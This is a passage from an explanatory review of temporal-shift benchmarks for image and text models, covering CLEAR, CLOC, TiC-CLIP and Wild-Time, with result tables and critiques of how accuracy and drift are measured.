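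For the competition, each team submitted ten models, one per period, and the organizers tested each on private test images from every period. The rules in AIcrowd's *CVPR 2022 CLEAR Challenge* banned pretrained networks and additional labelled data. Teams could use unlimited memory but could train for at most 12 hours per period on one graphics card. The organizers explain in CLEAR Benchmark's *1st CLEAR Challenge (CVPR'22)* that computing time is usually a tighter limit in practice than storage.

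AIcrowd, the site that hosted the competition, lists these scores for CLEAR-10, the original ten-concept version:

| Entry | Same-period mean (%) | Next-period mean (%) | Mean over all future cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 91.2 | 90.1 | 88.5 |
| Baseline, ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 61.8 |

The winner's accuracy was 2.7 points lower on the average future period than on its own training period, while the baseline's was 8.0 points lower. The leading teams replayed images from earlier periods, trained on heavily altered copies of each picture, and used training objectives meant to help networks generalize. None of these techniques is designed to predict how photographs will change. Better training in general seems to have both raised accuracy and reduced its decline over time.

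### How much CLEAR drifts

Liu and colleagues used both versions of CLEAR to test a method for temporal domain generalization, with ordinary training (ERM) as a baseline. They trained on periods 1 to 5 and tested on periods 6 to 10. The table gives their ERM results for CLEAR and three *Wild-Time* datasets. They grouped the school portraits into four-year periods and trained on data up to 1993, so the portrait scores are higher than those for the cut at 1970.

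| Dataset | First later period (%) | Average of all later periods (%) | Worst later period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-10 | 80.83 | 81.20 | 80.83 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.92 | 63.19 | 62.62 |
| School portraits | 89.30 | 88.46 | 86.81 |
| HuffPost headlines | 72.74 | 71.50 | 69.63 |
| arXiv titles | 57.49 | 52.38 | 49.28 |

On CLEAR-10, accuracy is roughly flat across the later periods. It was lowest in the first and averaged about 81.3% over the other four. With 3,000 test images per period, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the small rise could be sampling noise.

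On CLEAR-100, the last four periods averaged 63.0%, a slight decline of 0.9 points from the first period after training. The competition slides imply almost the same rate. After its first step, the model from period 1 lost 2.8 points over eight steps, or 0.35 per step. The last four CLEAR-100 test periods are on average 2.5 steps beyond the first, so this rate predicts a loss of 0.9 points. The networks differ, so the close match is partly luck, but both results indicate slow drift.

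Liu and colleagues also tested whether recent data are more useful than older data. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned the network on one period at a time and compared the version tuned on the last training period with one tuned on a randomly chosen period. On the school portraits, the first averaged 95.42% on later periods and the second 87.46%. The choice of period made almost no difference on CLEAR, where the scores were 81.53% and 81.63% on CLEAR-10 and 63.16% and 63.26% on CLEAR-100.

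The flat curve is consistent with the fall from 90% to 82%. The model whose accuracy fell was trained on labelled images from only one period, and its last test was nine periods away. A model trained on five periods has more varied training data, and its last test is only five periods away. If the periods were equally long, the five test periods would cover about four years, compared with twenty for the school portraits. Buses and sweaters may change little in four years.

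Researchers still use CLEAR to test methods on natural change. *DuoCL* (November 2026), a study of continual learning, includes both versions among its benchmarks. *T-QPM* (2026) compares periods 2 and 8 as examples from before and after "substantial temporal drift". That drift could lower an ordinary classifier's score by only a few points, so a method could score well on period 8 without accounting for the drift.

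### What the selection may have left out

Some of the stability comes from the design. Every class has 300 images in every period, so there is no label shift, although the real mix of subjects on Flickr surely changed between 2004 and 2014.

Selecting pictures with CLIP may also have reduced the drift, because it probably favored the most recognizable examples from each period, and these may have changed least. The pictures most similar to "a photo of a camera" are probably clear shots of typical cameras. An unusual new design, or a phone used as a camera, could fall outside the top 0.1% and never reach the crowd workers. Removing pictures that match several concepts could have a similar effect, since new products often combine the functions of old ones.

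This is a hypothesis, and some evidence is against it. Lin and colleagues show cameras that range from a 2006 Canon to an iPhone 5, so CLIP's selection can include recent forms of a concept. Flickr photographs may also change little over time even without CLIP's selection. In *TiC-CLIP* (2023), two families of CLIP models differed considerably on a retrieval task built from dated web images, but were similarly robust on Flickr data. Researchers could test the hypothesis by sampling pictures at random from each period, asking people to label them without CLIP's ranking, and measuring whether the model from period 1 loses more than 8 points on the new test set for period 10.

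## Larger photograph streams: CLOC and TiC-CLIP

CLEAR has only 33,000 labelled photographs because people had to check every one. Two much larger collections, CLOC and TiC-CLIP, avoid this checking by using information that already comes with each picture. CLOC uses the place where the photograph was taken as its label, and TiC-CLIP uses the text that appears with an image on a web page.

### Locating 39 million Flickr photographs

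*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) introduced CLOC, short for continual localization. CLOC draws on the same pool of Flickr pictures as CLEAR and orders about 39 million photographs from 2006 to 2014 by date. The model must choose which of 712 map cells each photograph comes from. Many photographs contain few clues to their location. A birthday cake, for example, looks much the same in Ohio and in Kent. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary training reaches only 10% to 20% accuracy.

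When Cai and colleagues trained a network only on photographs from 2010, its accuracy dropped on other years, so the photographs do drift. Label shift may be part of the cause, since the places where Flickr's users live and travel probably changed over those years.

CLOC tests and trains a model on the same stream of photographs, without a fixed cut between training and test years. The model receives 256 photographs at a time, predicts where they come from, and then trains on the correct answers before the next group arrives. Online accuracy is the running average of its accuracy on these predictions. It resembles a next-period mean with periods of about half an hour, since the stream averages roughly 12,000 photographs a day. At the end, the researchers also test the model on held-out photographs from the whole stream to see how much it has retained.

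Models that did well on the next photographs often did badly on earlier ones. In later work, Cai and colleagues attributed this to an inherent conflict between learning new things and remembering old ones. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues blamed the benchmark's scoring method.

### Repeated labels

People tend to upload the photographs from a trip together, so neighbouring photographs in the stream often come from the same place. Suppose ten photographs arrive in the invented order below, and a predictor always repeats the correct answer for the previous photograph.

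| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True place | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Prediction | – | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Rome | Rome |

The predictor gets seven of its nine answers right, or 78%, without using the pictures at all.

Hammoud and colleagues tried this on real data with a "blind classifier", which predicts the most common label among the last few photographs. On CLOC it scored 17% using the last ten labels, which is within the range that ordinary training on the pictures achieves and far above the 2% they report for random guessing. They also tested it on CGLM, a stream of about 460,000 Wikimedia Commons pictures of 10,788 landmarks. Repeating the last label was right 50% of the time on CGLM, against 0.01% for random guessing.

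Cai and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They included a blind predictor among their baselines and scored the model on photographs by a different user from the one whose photographs it had just trained on. Later researchers dropped the requirement for a different user. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) processes one photograph at a time and scores the model on the next one. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* almost doubled the best earlier accuracy on CLOC, but it also used the unfiltered stream, so some of the gain could come from repeated labels.

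Neural networks can exploit the repetition too. To show this, Hammoud and colleagues built a deliberately bad method called OverAdapt. It takes a network pretrained on Instagram pictures, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer only on the most recent photographs. They compared it with training a whole network on recent photographs, and with training the same kind of network on photographs drawn at random from everything seen so far:

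| Training | CGLM, next photographs (%) | CGLM, earlier photographs (%) | CLOC, next photographs (%) | CLOC, earlier photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent photographs, last layer only (OverAdapt) | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Recent photographs, whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random past photographs, whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

The last two rows differ only in which photographs the network trains on. Training on recent photographs raised the score on the photographs that came next by 44 points on CGLM and 10 on CLOC, but the network forgot almost everything it had learned.

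Whether this counts as cheating depends on the use. A service that learned each photograph's true location moments after guessing it could reasonably use that location for the next guess. Most systems get correct answers much later or never, so high online accuracy would be misleading for them.

### Skipping ahead in the stream

Hammoud and colleagues fix this by leaving a gap between training and testing. After a model trains on photograph t, they test it on photograph t + 1 + S, where S is the number of photographs skipped. They call the result near-future accuracy. In the invented sequence, with a gap of four, the answer to photograph 1 serves as the prediction for photograph 6, the answer to photograph 2 for photograph 7, and so on, and all five predictions are wrong.

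The researchers set S by increasing the gap until the blind classifier did no better than random guessing. The gap needed was 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. They chose the smallest gap that worked so that the data would drift as little as possible across it.

With the gap, the two methods that train on recent photographs lost about 70 points on CGLM and at least 20 on CLOC. Training on random past photographs scored about the same as before and beat both. The researchers then compared five methods that reuse old photographs. When they allowed several updates per group of new photographs, the best was CosineFC, which replaces the network's last layer with one based on cosine similarity. It scored 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. With only one update per group, ACM scored highest on CGLM, with 29%. ACM doesn't train a network. It stores the features of past photographs and labels a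 new one by its two nearest neighbours.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that methods that retain old knowledge also adapt better. Repeating labels does not improve near-future accuracy, but the measure gives limited evidence about drift over years, because its gap of 16,384 photographs is only a little more than a day of uploads on average. Testing how a model trained in 2008 would do in 2014 requires a much longer gap, like the one in Cai and colleagues' experiment with 2010.

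### Dating 12.7 billion pictures and captions

*TiC-CLIP*, by Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, studies how quickly models like CLIP go out of date and how much computation it takes to update them. Its largest dataset contains 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. The pairs come from DataComp, a public collection without dates, extracted from Common Crawl's regular snapshots of the web.

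Garg and colleagues recovered the dates by repeating the extraction and finding the earliest snapshot in which each pair appeared. This gives a date to the nearest month, although their experiments use years. They lost about 0.1 billion pairs that were no longer online. To check the dates, they compared them with the true upload times of 10,000 Flickr images in the collection and found that the two were correlated.

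The dates are biased late, because a picture can be online for years before a crawler finds it. A photograph from 2006 is dated 2014 at the earliest, when the snapshots used here begin. The later years therefore include old pictures, which probably makes the years look more alike than they were.

Garg and colleagues also built two smaller datasets from sources that already had dates: 15 million captioned Flickr pictures up to 2014 and 12 million Reddit posts from 2011 to 2020.

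The main test for each year is retrieval. Garg and colleagues drew 4,000 random picture-caption pairs from that year's web data, repeated the draw three times, and removed the test pairs from the training data. The model has to match each picture with its caption, or each caption with its picture, and the score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks the right match first.

A second test uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. The researchers kept pictures whose caption names exactly one class and is close enough in meaning to that class's definition. They avoided filtering with CLIP in case it favoured some years. They found that a common CLIP-based filter kept a larger share of old data than of new. This strengthens the suspicion that CLIP's selection reduced the drift in CLEAR, though this filter chose training data from the whole web, while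 CLEAR used CLIP to choose examples of ten concepts.

### How much an older CLIP lost

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on data up to 2020. Garg and colleagues compared them with newer models, trained on data up to 2022, from the open repository OpenCLIP. OpenAI's models were about 8% less accurate on retrieval tasks from 2021 and 2022, but they looked slightly more robust than the newer models on the usual variants of ImageNet, which have no dates.

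Much of the loss seems to come from new subjects. The difference was larger for captions that mention Covid, which couldn't have appeared in most of OpenAI's training data, and very small for pictures from Flickr. Across all the ImageNet classes it was only about 1%, but for motor vehicles it was about 4% according to the main text and 7% according to the appendix. Some labels also changed meaning, as pictures of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical masks.

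The newer models were trained on pages from Common Crawl, which might have included some of the test pairs. Garg and colleagues retrained similar models without those pairs and found the same trend. OpenAI's private training collection is a harder problem because it differs from the others in more than its date.

The researchers avoided that problem by training a new model from scratch for each successive year, using all the data available up to then. They compared each model's score on its latest training year with its scores on other years. On a version of the web data with about a billion pairs before filtering, scores averaged 13.3 points lower on later years and 2.2 points higher on earlier ones. Some of the large drop on later years may be because later test pairs are harder.

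The same comparison gave a loss of 3.4 points on the smaller Reddit dataset and 24.0 points on the Flickr dataset. The Flickr loss is surprising because OpenAI's models lost so little on Flickr pictures. As with CLEAR, the cause could be related uploads in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier only for the training years. The same kind of repetition inflated scores on CLOC, and here it would have inflated the loss.

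### What continued training saves

Training from scratch every year is expensive. Suppose each year's new data calls for C units of computing. Full retraining costs C in the first year, 2C in the second, and so on, because the collection keeps growing. The alternative is to continue from last year's model with experience replay and spend only C each year. Over T years the costs are

full retraining = C + 2C + … + TC = T(T + 1)C / 2

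continued training = TC,

so continued training is cheaper by a factor of (T + 1) / 2. The web data has seven steps, because Garg and colleagues merged the small early years, which gives a factor of 4. The Flickr and Reddit datasets have four steps each, which gives 2.5. These savings follow from the chosen budgets. The experiments had to establish how much accuracy the cheaper method gives up.

The table shows results for the billion-pair version. "Earlier", "same" and "later" are averages over the three parts of the accuracy matrix. Garg and colleagues call full retraining "Oracle", although it trains on all the years so far and no later ones.

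| Method | Relative computing cost | Retrieval, earlier years (%) | Retrieval, same year (%) | Retrieval, later years (%) | ImageNet, final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining each year | 4 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| Continued training, all old data replayed | 1 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| The same, with extra computing | 1.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| Continued training, new data only | 1 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 44.7 |

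Replay with extra compute almost matched full retraining while still using about 2.7 times less compute. Without the extra compute, it scored 4.7 points lower than full retraining on ImageNet. Replaying only a sample of the old data, drawn equally from each past year, came within 2 points of replaying all of it.

All four methods score between 41.1% and 41.8% on later years, so replay made almost no difference on future data. It did help preserve performance on earlier years and on ImageNet. At a smaller scale, Garg and colleagues also tried EWC, which scored slightly lower on later years than plain continued training. Its score fell further as they strengthened its limits on parameter changes.

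Continued training also saves compute only if someone needs an up-to-date model every year. Someone who needs only one model, in 2022, could train it from scratch with 7C, the same total compute as seven years of continued training.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found a similar saving for text in *TiC-LM*. They built a dated collection from 114 Common Crawl snapshots to train language models. By including a fixed share of old data in each update, they matched the prediction error of retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less computing. Replaying old data mattered more for general web text than for specific domains.

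### Dated image collections since TiC-CLIP

TiC-CLIP updates its models in a few very large steps. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) studies up to 200 small updates, which is closer to how a team with a limited budget works. It orders the data in four ways, so it tests updating in general more than change from year to year.

Several newer collections instead test whether models can predict dates. *A Matter of Time* (2025) gave 37 models more than 10,000 dated images and asked for the year. It found that the models' internal representations of years lie roughly along a curve in chronological order. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the construction years of 55,546 buildings dating from 1001 to 2024. Models were up to 34% more accurate on famous buildings than on ordinary ones, which suggests that they had memorized facts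 about the famous ones. A model could do well on either task and still lose accuracy on new pictures.

Other projects are closer to the original question. Pegeot (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, proposed adding VCT-107, a dataset for studying the effect of time on pictures, to the two image tasks in *Wild-Time*. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) introduced StreamTrap, which divides each wildlife camera's pictures into consecutive intervals. The model is tested on one interval and then updated before the next. Because each camera is fixed, StreamTrap avoids the changes of place that complicate the satellite images, although seasons, weather and the local animals still change. The study found that even models pretrained on biological images need adapting. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests image recognition in seven categories,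 one of which is concepts affected by temporal change. It started from a pool of 47,747 images.

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues reported how accurately two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, judged whether a Reddit picture and its title were true or fake. They used 10,000 examples for each year from 2012 to 2019. Both models were substantially more accurate on later years. Google released the models long after 2019, so the results don't show how they perform on data from after their training. Each year had the same balance of true and fake posts, so a changing mix of labels can't explain the rise, but the later posts may have been easier.

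Thomas and colleagues also checked how well the score on one year predicts the score on a later one. The prediction error grew steadily with the gap between the years, so a test on 2018 posts predicts performance on 2019 posts better than a test on 2012 posts does.

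## Do methods built for spatial shift help?

Researchers developed CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO for models that must work at a new hospital, camera site or region. In 2022 Yao and colleagues adapted these methods to time-stamped data and compared them with ordinary training (ERM), and two other groups repeated parts of the comparison in 2025. When tested on later data, the adapted methods usually did no better than ordinary training, and often did clearly worse.

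### What each method minimizes

Let R_d(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training examples from domain d. Here a domain is a stretch of time, though originally it was a place or source.

CORAL works on the features that a network computes before it picks a label. It minimizes

average loss + λ × Σ ( ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖² ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of domains a and b. The term μ_a is the average of the features in domain a, and C_a is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 only the ordinary loss is left, while a large λ pushes the network towards features that look alike in every domain.

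IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, lets the features vary but tries to keep their link with the label fixed. It treats the model as a feature extractor Φ followed by a classifier. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, state the aim as a condition on Φ:

P(Y | Φ(X), d) = P(Y | Φ(X)) for every domain d.

In words, once the features are known, the domain gives no further information about the label. This is hard to check directly, so Yao and colleagues used a standard approximation, which minimizes

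Σ_d [ R_d(f) + λ × s_d² ].

Here s_d is the rate at which the loss in domain d changes as all the model's output scores grow by the same factor. If s_d is zero in every domain, making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any of them, which suggests that the same classifier suits every domain.

GroupDRO minimizes the loss in whichever domain is worst:

minimize over f: max_d R_d(f).

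Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in three equally large domains, and another has a loss of 0.5 in each. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is lower for the first model, at 0.4. The second model is better under GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst domain.

The last two methods change the training examples and leave the loss alone. Mixup blends two random examples, labels included:

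x′ = m·x₁ + (1 − m)·x₂ and y′ = m·y₁ + (1 − m)·y₂,

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. With m = 0.7, the network might see a portrait that is 70% one student and 30% another, with a label that is 70% male and 30% female. LISA, in the version that Yao and colleagues used, blends only examples with the same label, so y′ stays the same. If the two portraits come from different decades, the blend blurs the marks of either decade while keeping what the two students have in common. For headlines, titles and hospital records, where averaging the raw input makes no sense, the researchers blended the network's internal features.

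### Turning a timeline into domains

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need domain labels, which Yao and colleagues create by sliding a window of L periods along the timeline and treating each position as a domain. T periods therefore give T − L + 1 domains. With seven periods and a window of three, the five domains are periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. The published version of *Wild-Time* uses the same example, but its diagram and caption mistakenly give only four domains.

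The experiments mostly did not use every possible window either. The appendix to *Wild-Time* lists these settings:

| Task | Training periods | Window length | Windows by the formula | Windows listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 41 | 5 | 37 | 10 |
| Satellite images | 11 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Headlines | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paper titles | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The listed windows match the formula only for the headlines. For the hospital records, the list gives a window length of three, although there are only two three-year blocks to train on. Users set both the number and length of the windows in the public code for *Wild-Time*, so these values don't have to follow the formula. The list gives no starting years. If the ten portrait windows began in consecutive years, they would cover only 14 of the 41 training years.

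Overlapping windows also change how much weight each period gets in training. In the example with seven periods, the middle ones belong to three windows each, but the first and last belong to only one. Yao and colleagues draw training examples equally from each window, so if the periods are the same size, the last one supplies 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 of the examples instead of 1/7. In the headline data, 2015 supplies 33% of the training examples under ordinary training but only about 18% under the windowed scheme. This is a drawback when testing on 2016, because 2015 is the closest training year.

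The three methods did score higher with the windows than without them in 13 of 18 comparisons. GroupDRO improved on all six tasks, but IRM improved on only two.

### The comparison of 13 methods

Yao and colleagues ran 13 methods on six tasks with a fixed cut between training and test years. The table gives the average score over the later periods, in per cent, using AUC for mortality and accuracy for the other tasks.

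| Method | Portraits | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | Headlines | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| CORAL, windowed | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM, windowed | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO, windowed | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
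| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| SimCLR | 78.6 | 44.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SwAV | 78.4 | 44.9 | – | – | – | – |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

The three windowed methods beat ordinary training in 4 of their 18 scores. Three of the four are on hospital mortality, where ordinary training's standard deviation over three seeds was 8.96 points. CORAL has the largest lead there, 5.1 points, but the standard error of that difference is about √[(8.96² + 2.57²) / 3] = 5.4 points. CORAL was slightly behind ordinary training in the worse of the two later blocks. IRM's one-point lead on the portraits, the fourth win, is also well within the noise.

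The losses are much more certain. The three methods scored between 4.6 and 10.2 points below ordinary training on satellite images, and between 3.6 and 10.2 points below it on paper titles. All standard deviations in those comparisons were 1.2 points or less. Guo and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from such methods in their clinical test on the same hospital's records.

The comparison on the portraits may have been unfair, because the appendix lists a learning rate of 0.1 for the windowed methods there, 100 times the rate in the general settings. That figure could be a typing error.

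SimCLR and SwAV were also at a disadvantage because they had only the labelled training set to learn from, with no extra unlabelled pictures. On the portraits, they also spent 2,700 of their 3,000 training steps on pretraining without labels, leaving 300 for the task itself. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what pretraining on a larger collection would do.

### The exceptions

All four continual learning methods beat ordinary training on later paper titles, scoring between 50.2% and 50.4% compared with 45.9%. Their accuracy fell by only about one point from the training years to the later ones, compared with 7.8 points for ordinary training, partly because they scored about two points lower on the training years. When Yao and colleagues replaced DistilBERT with other language models, fine-tuning, one of the four methods, still beat ordinary training by 3.5 points with BERT and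 4.5 points with ALBERT.

All four methods train on the years in order and finish with the most recent titles, and Yao and colleagues also explain the result this way. The safeguards against forgetting don't explain it, because plain fine-tuning did as well without them. On satellite images and mortality, however, all four were about ten points behind ordinary training, so finishing with recent data does not always help.

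On readmission, EWC scored 66.4% against 61.3%, but the task is a poor test of any method, so the result is weak evidence of a second success for continual learning. When Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a third of the training data, mixup and LISA both scored 30.29% in their worst block with every seed. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal unless their models predicted the same outcome for every patient in the block. In that case, predicting the opposite outcome for everyone would be right 69.71% of the time.

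No method in the main comparison reached that figure in either later block, and EWC reached about 68.1% in its better one. EWC may therefore lead only because its models predicted the more common outcome more often. A model that recognizes none of the codes in the records would also be expected to make the same prediction for everyone, which adds to the suspicion that the switch to ICD-10 damaged this task.

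LISA and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) had the best scores on the portraits, 4.2 and 4.8 points above ordinary training. The standard errors of those differences are about 4.5 and 4.0 points, so three seeds are too few to establish either gain. LISA's 1.9-point lead on paper titles is better supported, at about three standard errors. It also led there by 1.5 points with BERT and 0.8 with ALBERT.

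### Where the text and the tables disagree

Some of the conclusions in *Wild-Time* don't match its results table. According to the text, continual learning did worse than invariant learning on every task except the portraits. In the table, all four continual learning methods beat all five invariant ones on readmission and on paper titles. The claim is clearly true only for mortality. On satellite images, the invariant method GroupDRO scored below all four continual learning methods, and on headlines, the continual learning method SI beat every invariant method except mixup.

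With a third of the training data, mixup beat ordinary training by 3.1 points on satellite images, and fine-tuning beat it by 2.8 points on titles. Yet the paper's text states that ordinary training does better than invariant and continual learning when training data are scarce. Another table lists 81.98% as ordinary training's score on the portraits, but the main comparison lists that as fine-tuning's score.

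The overall conclusion survives these slips. No method was consistently better than ordinary training, and the tables support that.

### The 20% headline

The abstract of *Wild-Time* reports an average performance drop of 20% from the training years to the later years, but the average drop in the main results is smaller. For ordinary training, the six drops are 18.5, 4.0, 11.7, 18.0, 9.0 and 7.8 points, an average of 11.5 points. As a share of the score on the training years, the average drop is 14.6%.

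The full results in the appendix don't produce 20% either. Averaging over all the methods gives a drop of 10.7 points. Using the score from the worst later period instead of the average later score gives a drop of 17.7 points, or 22.3% in relative terms.

The 20% figure may be left over from an earlier version of *Wild-Time*, whose abstract gives the same figure and describes seven datasets, including one on drug discovery. The published benchmark has five datasets, although the text still refers to seven in one place. Adding the drug data back raises the average relative drop from 14.6% to 19.7%, if the score of a model trained on all years is used in place of the missing score on the training years. Adding the other excluded dataset as well lowers the average to 17.7%. This explanation is a guess, but the published tables support a figure of 11.5 points.

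### Which datasets got in

Yao and colleagues required that each dataset's shift occur naturally and that performance fall substantially and gradually. Two datasets did not meet these requirements, and the paper's appendix describes both.

The drug data come from BindingDB, a public database of how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target proteins, with measurements from patents, journals and laboratory tests. The model predicts binding strength and is scored by the correlation between predicted and true values. Training on 2013–2016 and testing on 2017–2020 gave a correlation of 0.357, compared with 0.724 for a model trained on a mixture of all years. The relative loss is far larger than on any of the six tasks kept in the benchmark. *Wild-Time* left the drug task out because performance collapsed suddenly in 2017 instead of declining gradually, but its public code still includes the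 data.

In the other dataset, on weather, the model predicts one of nine precipitation levels from 123 meteorological measurements. A model trained on October to April and tested on May to August had an accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 47.6% for a model trained on all months. The researchers left this dataset out because there was hardly any accuracy loss to recover.

So the benchmark includes neither a case where time mattered very little nor one where a model broke down at once. It kept the hospital records, although the coding change of 2015 was abrupt.

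Yao and colleagues chose each cut in time to make the gap for ordinary training as large as possible, which could also have biased the comparison of methods, probably in favour of the alternatives. The search would tend to pick a cut where ordinary training happened to do unusually badly, and there was no similar search for the other methods' worst cuts. This makes the alternatives' failure to beat ordinary training stronger evidence against them. It is also a reason to discount their few wins on the portraits and on mortality, the two tasks where ordinary training varied most.

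### Two reruns in 2025

Liu and colleagues retested IRM, CORAL, mixup and LISA while developing their own method. They moved the split between training and test years later for the portraits and satellite images, kept it the same for the headlines, and moved it one year earlier for the paper titles. They added the two versions of CLEAR and treated each period as a separate domain, without overlapping windows. They also included DiWA, which was designed for shifts between sources and averages the parameters of several models without imposing invariance. The table gives average accuracy on later periods, in per cent.

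| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Mixup | LISA | DiWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 88.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 60.8 |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 52.8 | 64.7 |
| Headlines | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Paper titles | 52.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.8 |

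On the portraits, split after 1993, every method outperformed ordinary training, IRM by six points. On the other five datasets, IRM and CORAL both did worse than ordinary training. Too little training is unlikely to be the reason. Liu and colleagues trained for 25 passes over the satellite images, up from about two and a half in the original comparison, and IRM and CORAL still scored 4.8 and 8.3 points below ordinary training.

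The result on the portraits may reflect a weak baseline more than a benefit of invariance. When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the ordinary loss on one period after another, in order, it averaged 94.7%, slightly above IRM, so a model doesn't need invariant features to do well on these later portraits. Invariance may still have helped, because the training data up to 1993 contain several reversals of fashion, and a cue that works in all of those periods has been tested more thoroughly than one that works only up to 1970. Nobody has run IRM with a series of different cutoff years to see whether its advantage grows as the training data include more reversals.

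DiWA has the best record in the table. It gained 6.9 points on the portraits, between 0.4 and 1.5 on three other datasets, and was level on the remaining two. This is consistent with SWA's good scores on the portraits in 2022. Averaging parameters seems to give a modest improvement, and when it fails to help, it reduces accuracy less than the penalties in IRM and CORAL do.

Madaan and colleagues used the Eval-Stream protocol, so their results don't depend on a single split between training and test years. They ran each method five times. "Latest model" means a network fine-tuned on each period in turn.

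| Method | Portraits (%) | Headlines (%) | Titles (%) | Satellite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| CORAL | 88.6 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |

All 12 scores for the invariant methods are below those of ordinary training, including the scores on the portraits. IRM's scores on the portraits and the titles may be wrong, because the published row for A-GEM has the same figures for both, including the standard deviations. One of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. The other ten scores still show the pattern. The latest model's lead of 4.5 points on titles also agrees with what fine-tuning achieved there in 2022.

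### Why the methods fail

One common explanation is that time periods are not interchangeable. A method that looks for what all training domains share assumes that a new domain will be of the same kind, which is reasonable for a tenth hospital after nine others. GroupDRO protects against any new mixture of the training domains. If a mixture takes a share p_d from each domain d, and the model's loss on that domain is R_d, the loss on the mixture is Σ p_d R_d, which can't exceed the largest R_d. But no mixture of paper titles from 2007 to 2016 includes a subject that first appeared in 2018, so this protection doesn't extend to it.

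Yao and colleagues suggest that invariance itself changes, so a feature may be stable only within a certain period. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) makes a related criticism of the benchmark, that it treats time as a set of domains and neglects its continuity. Results in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) give some support to both points. Fine-tuning with different weights for different past years improved a range of the *Wild-Time* methods on the portraits.

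The clearest test comes from an artificial dataset. Liu and colleagues also used handwritten digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, training on 0 to 50 degrees and testing on 60 to 80. The shift is a pure trend, and all the test data lie outside the training range. IRM was 3.1 points behind ordinary training at the first new angle and 11.4 points behind at the worst angle. CORAL was 5.1 and 20.9 points behind. Both methods fell further behind as the test moved along the trend, as this explanation predicts.

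On real data, by contrast, most of the damage from IRM seems to be a general loss of accuracy that is present from the start, regardless of later drift. On paper titles, IRM was 6.4 points behind in both the first year after the training period and the worst later year. On satellite images, its deficit shrank from 7.7 to 3.3 points. CLEAR has hardly any drift, yet IRM lost 4.2 points on the smaller version and 6.4 on the larger.

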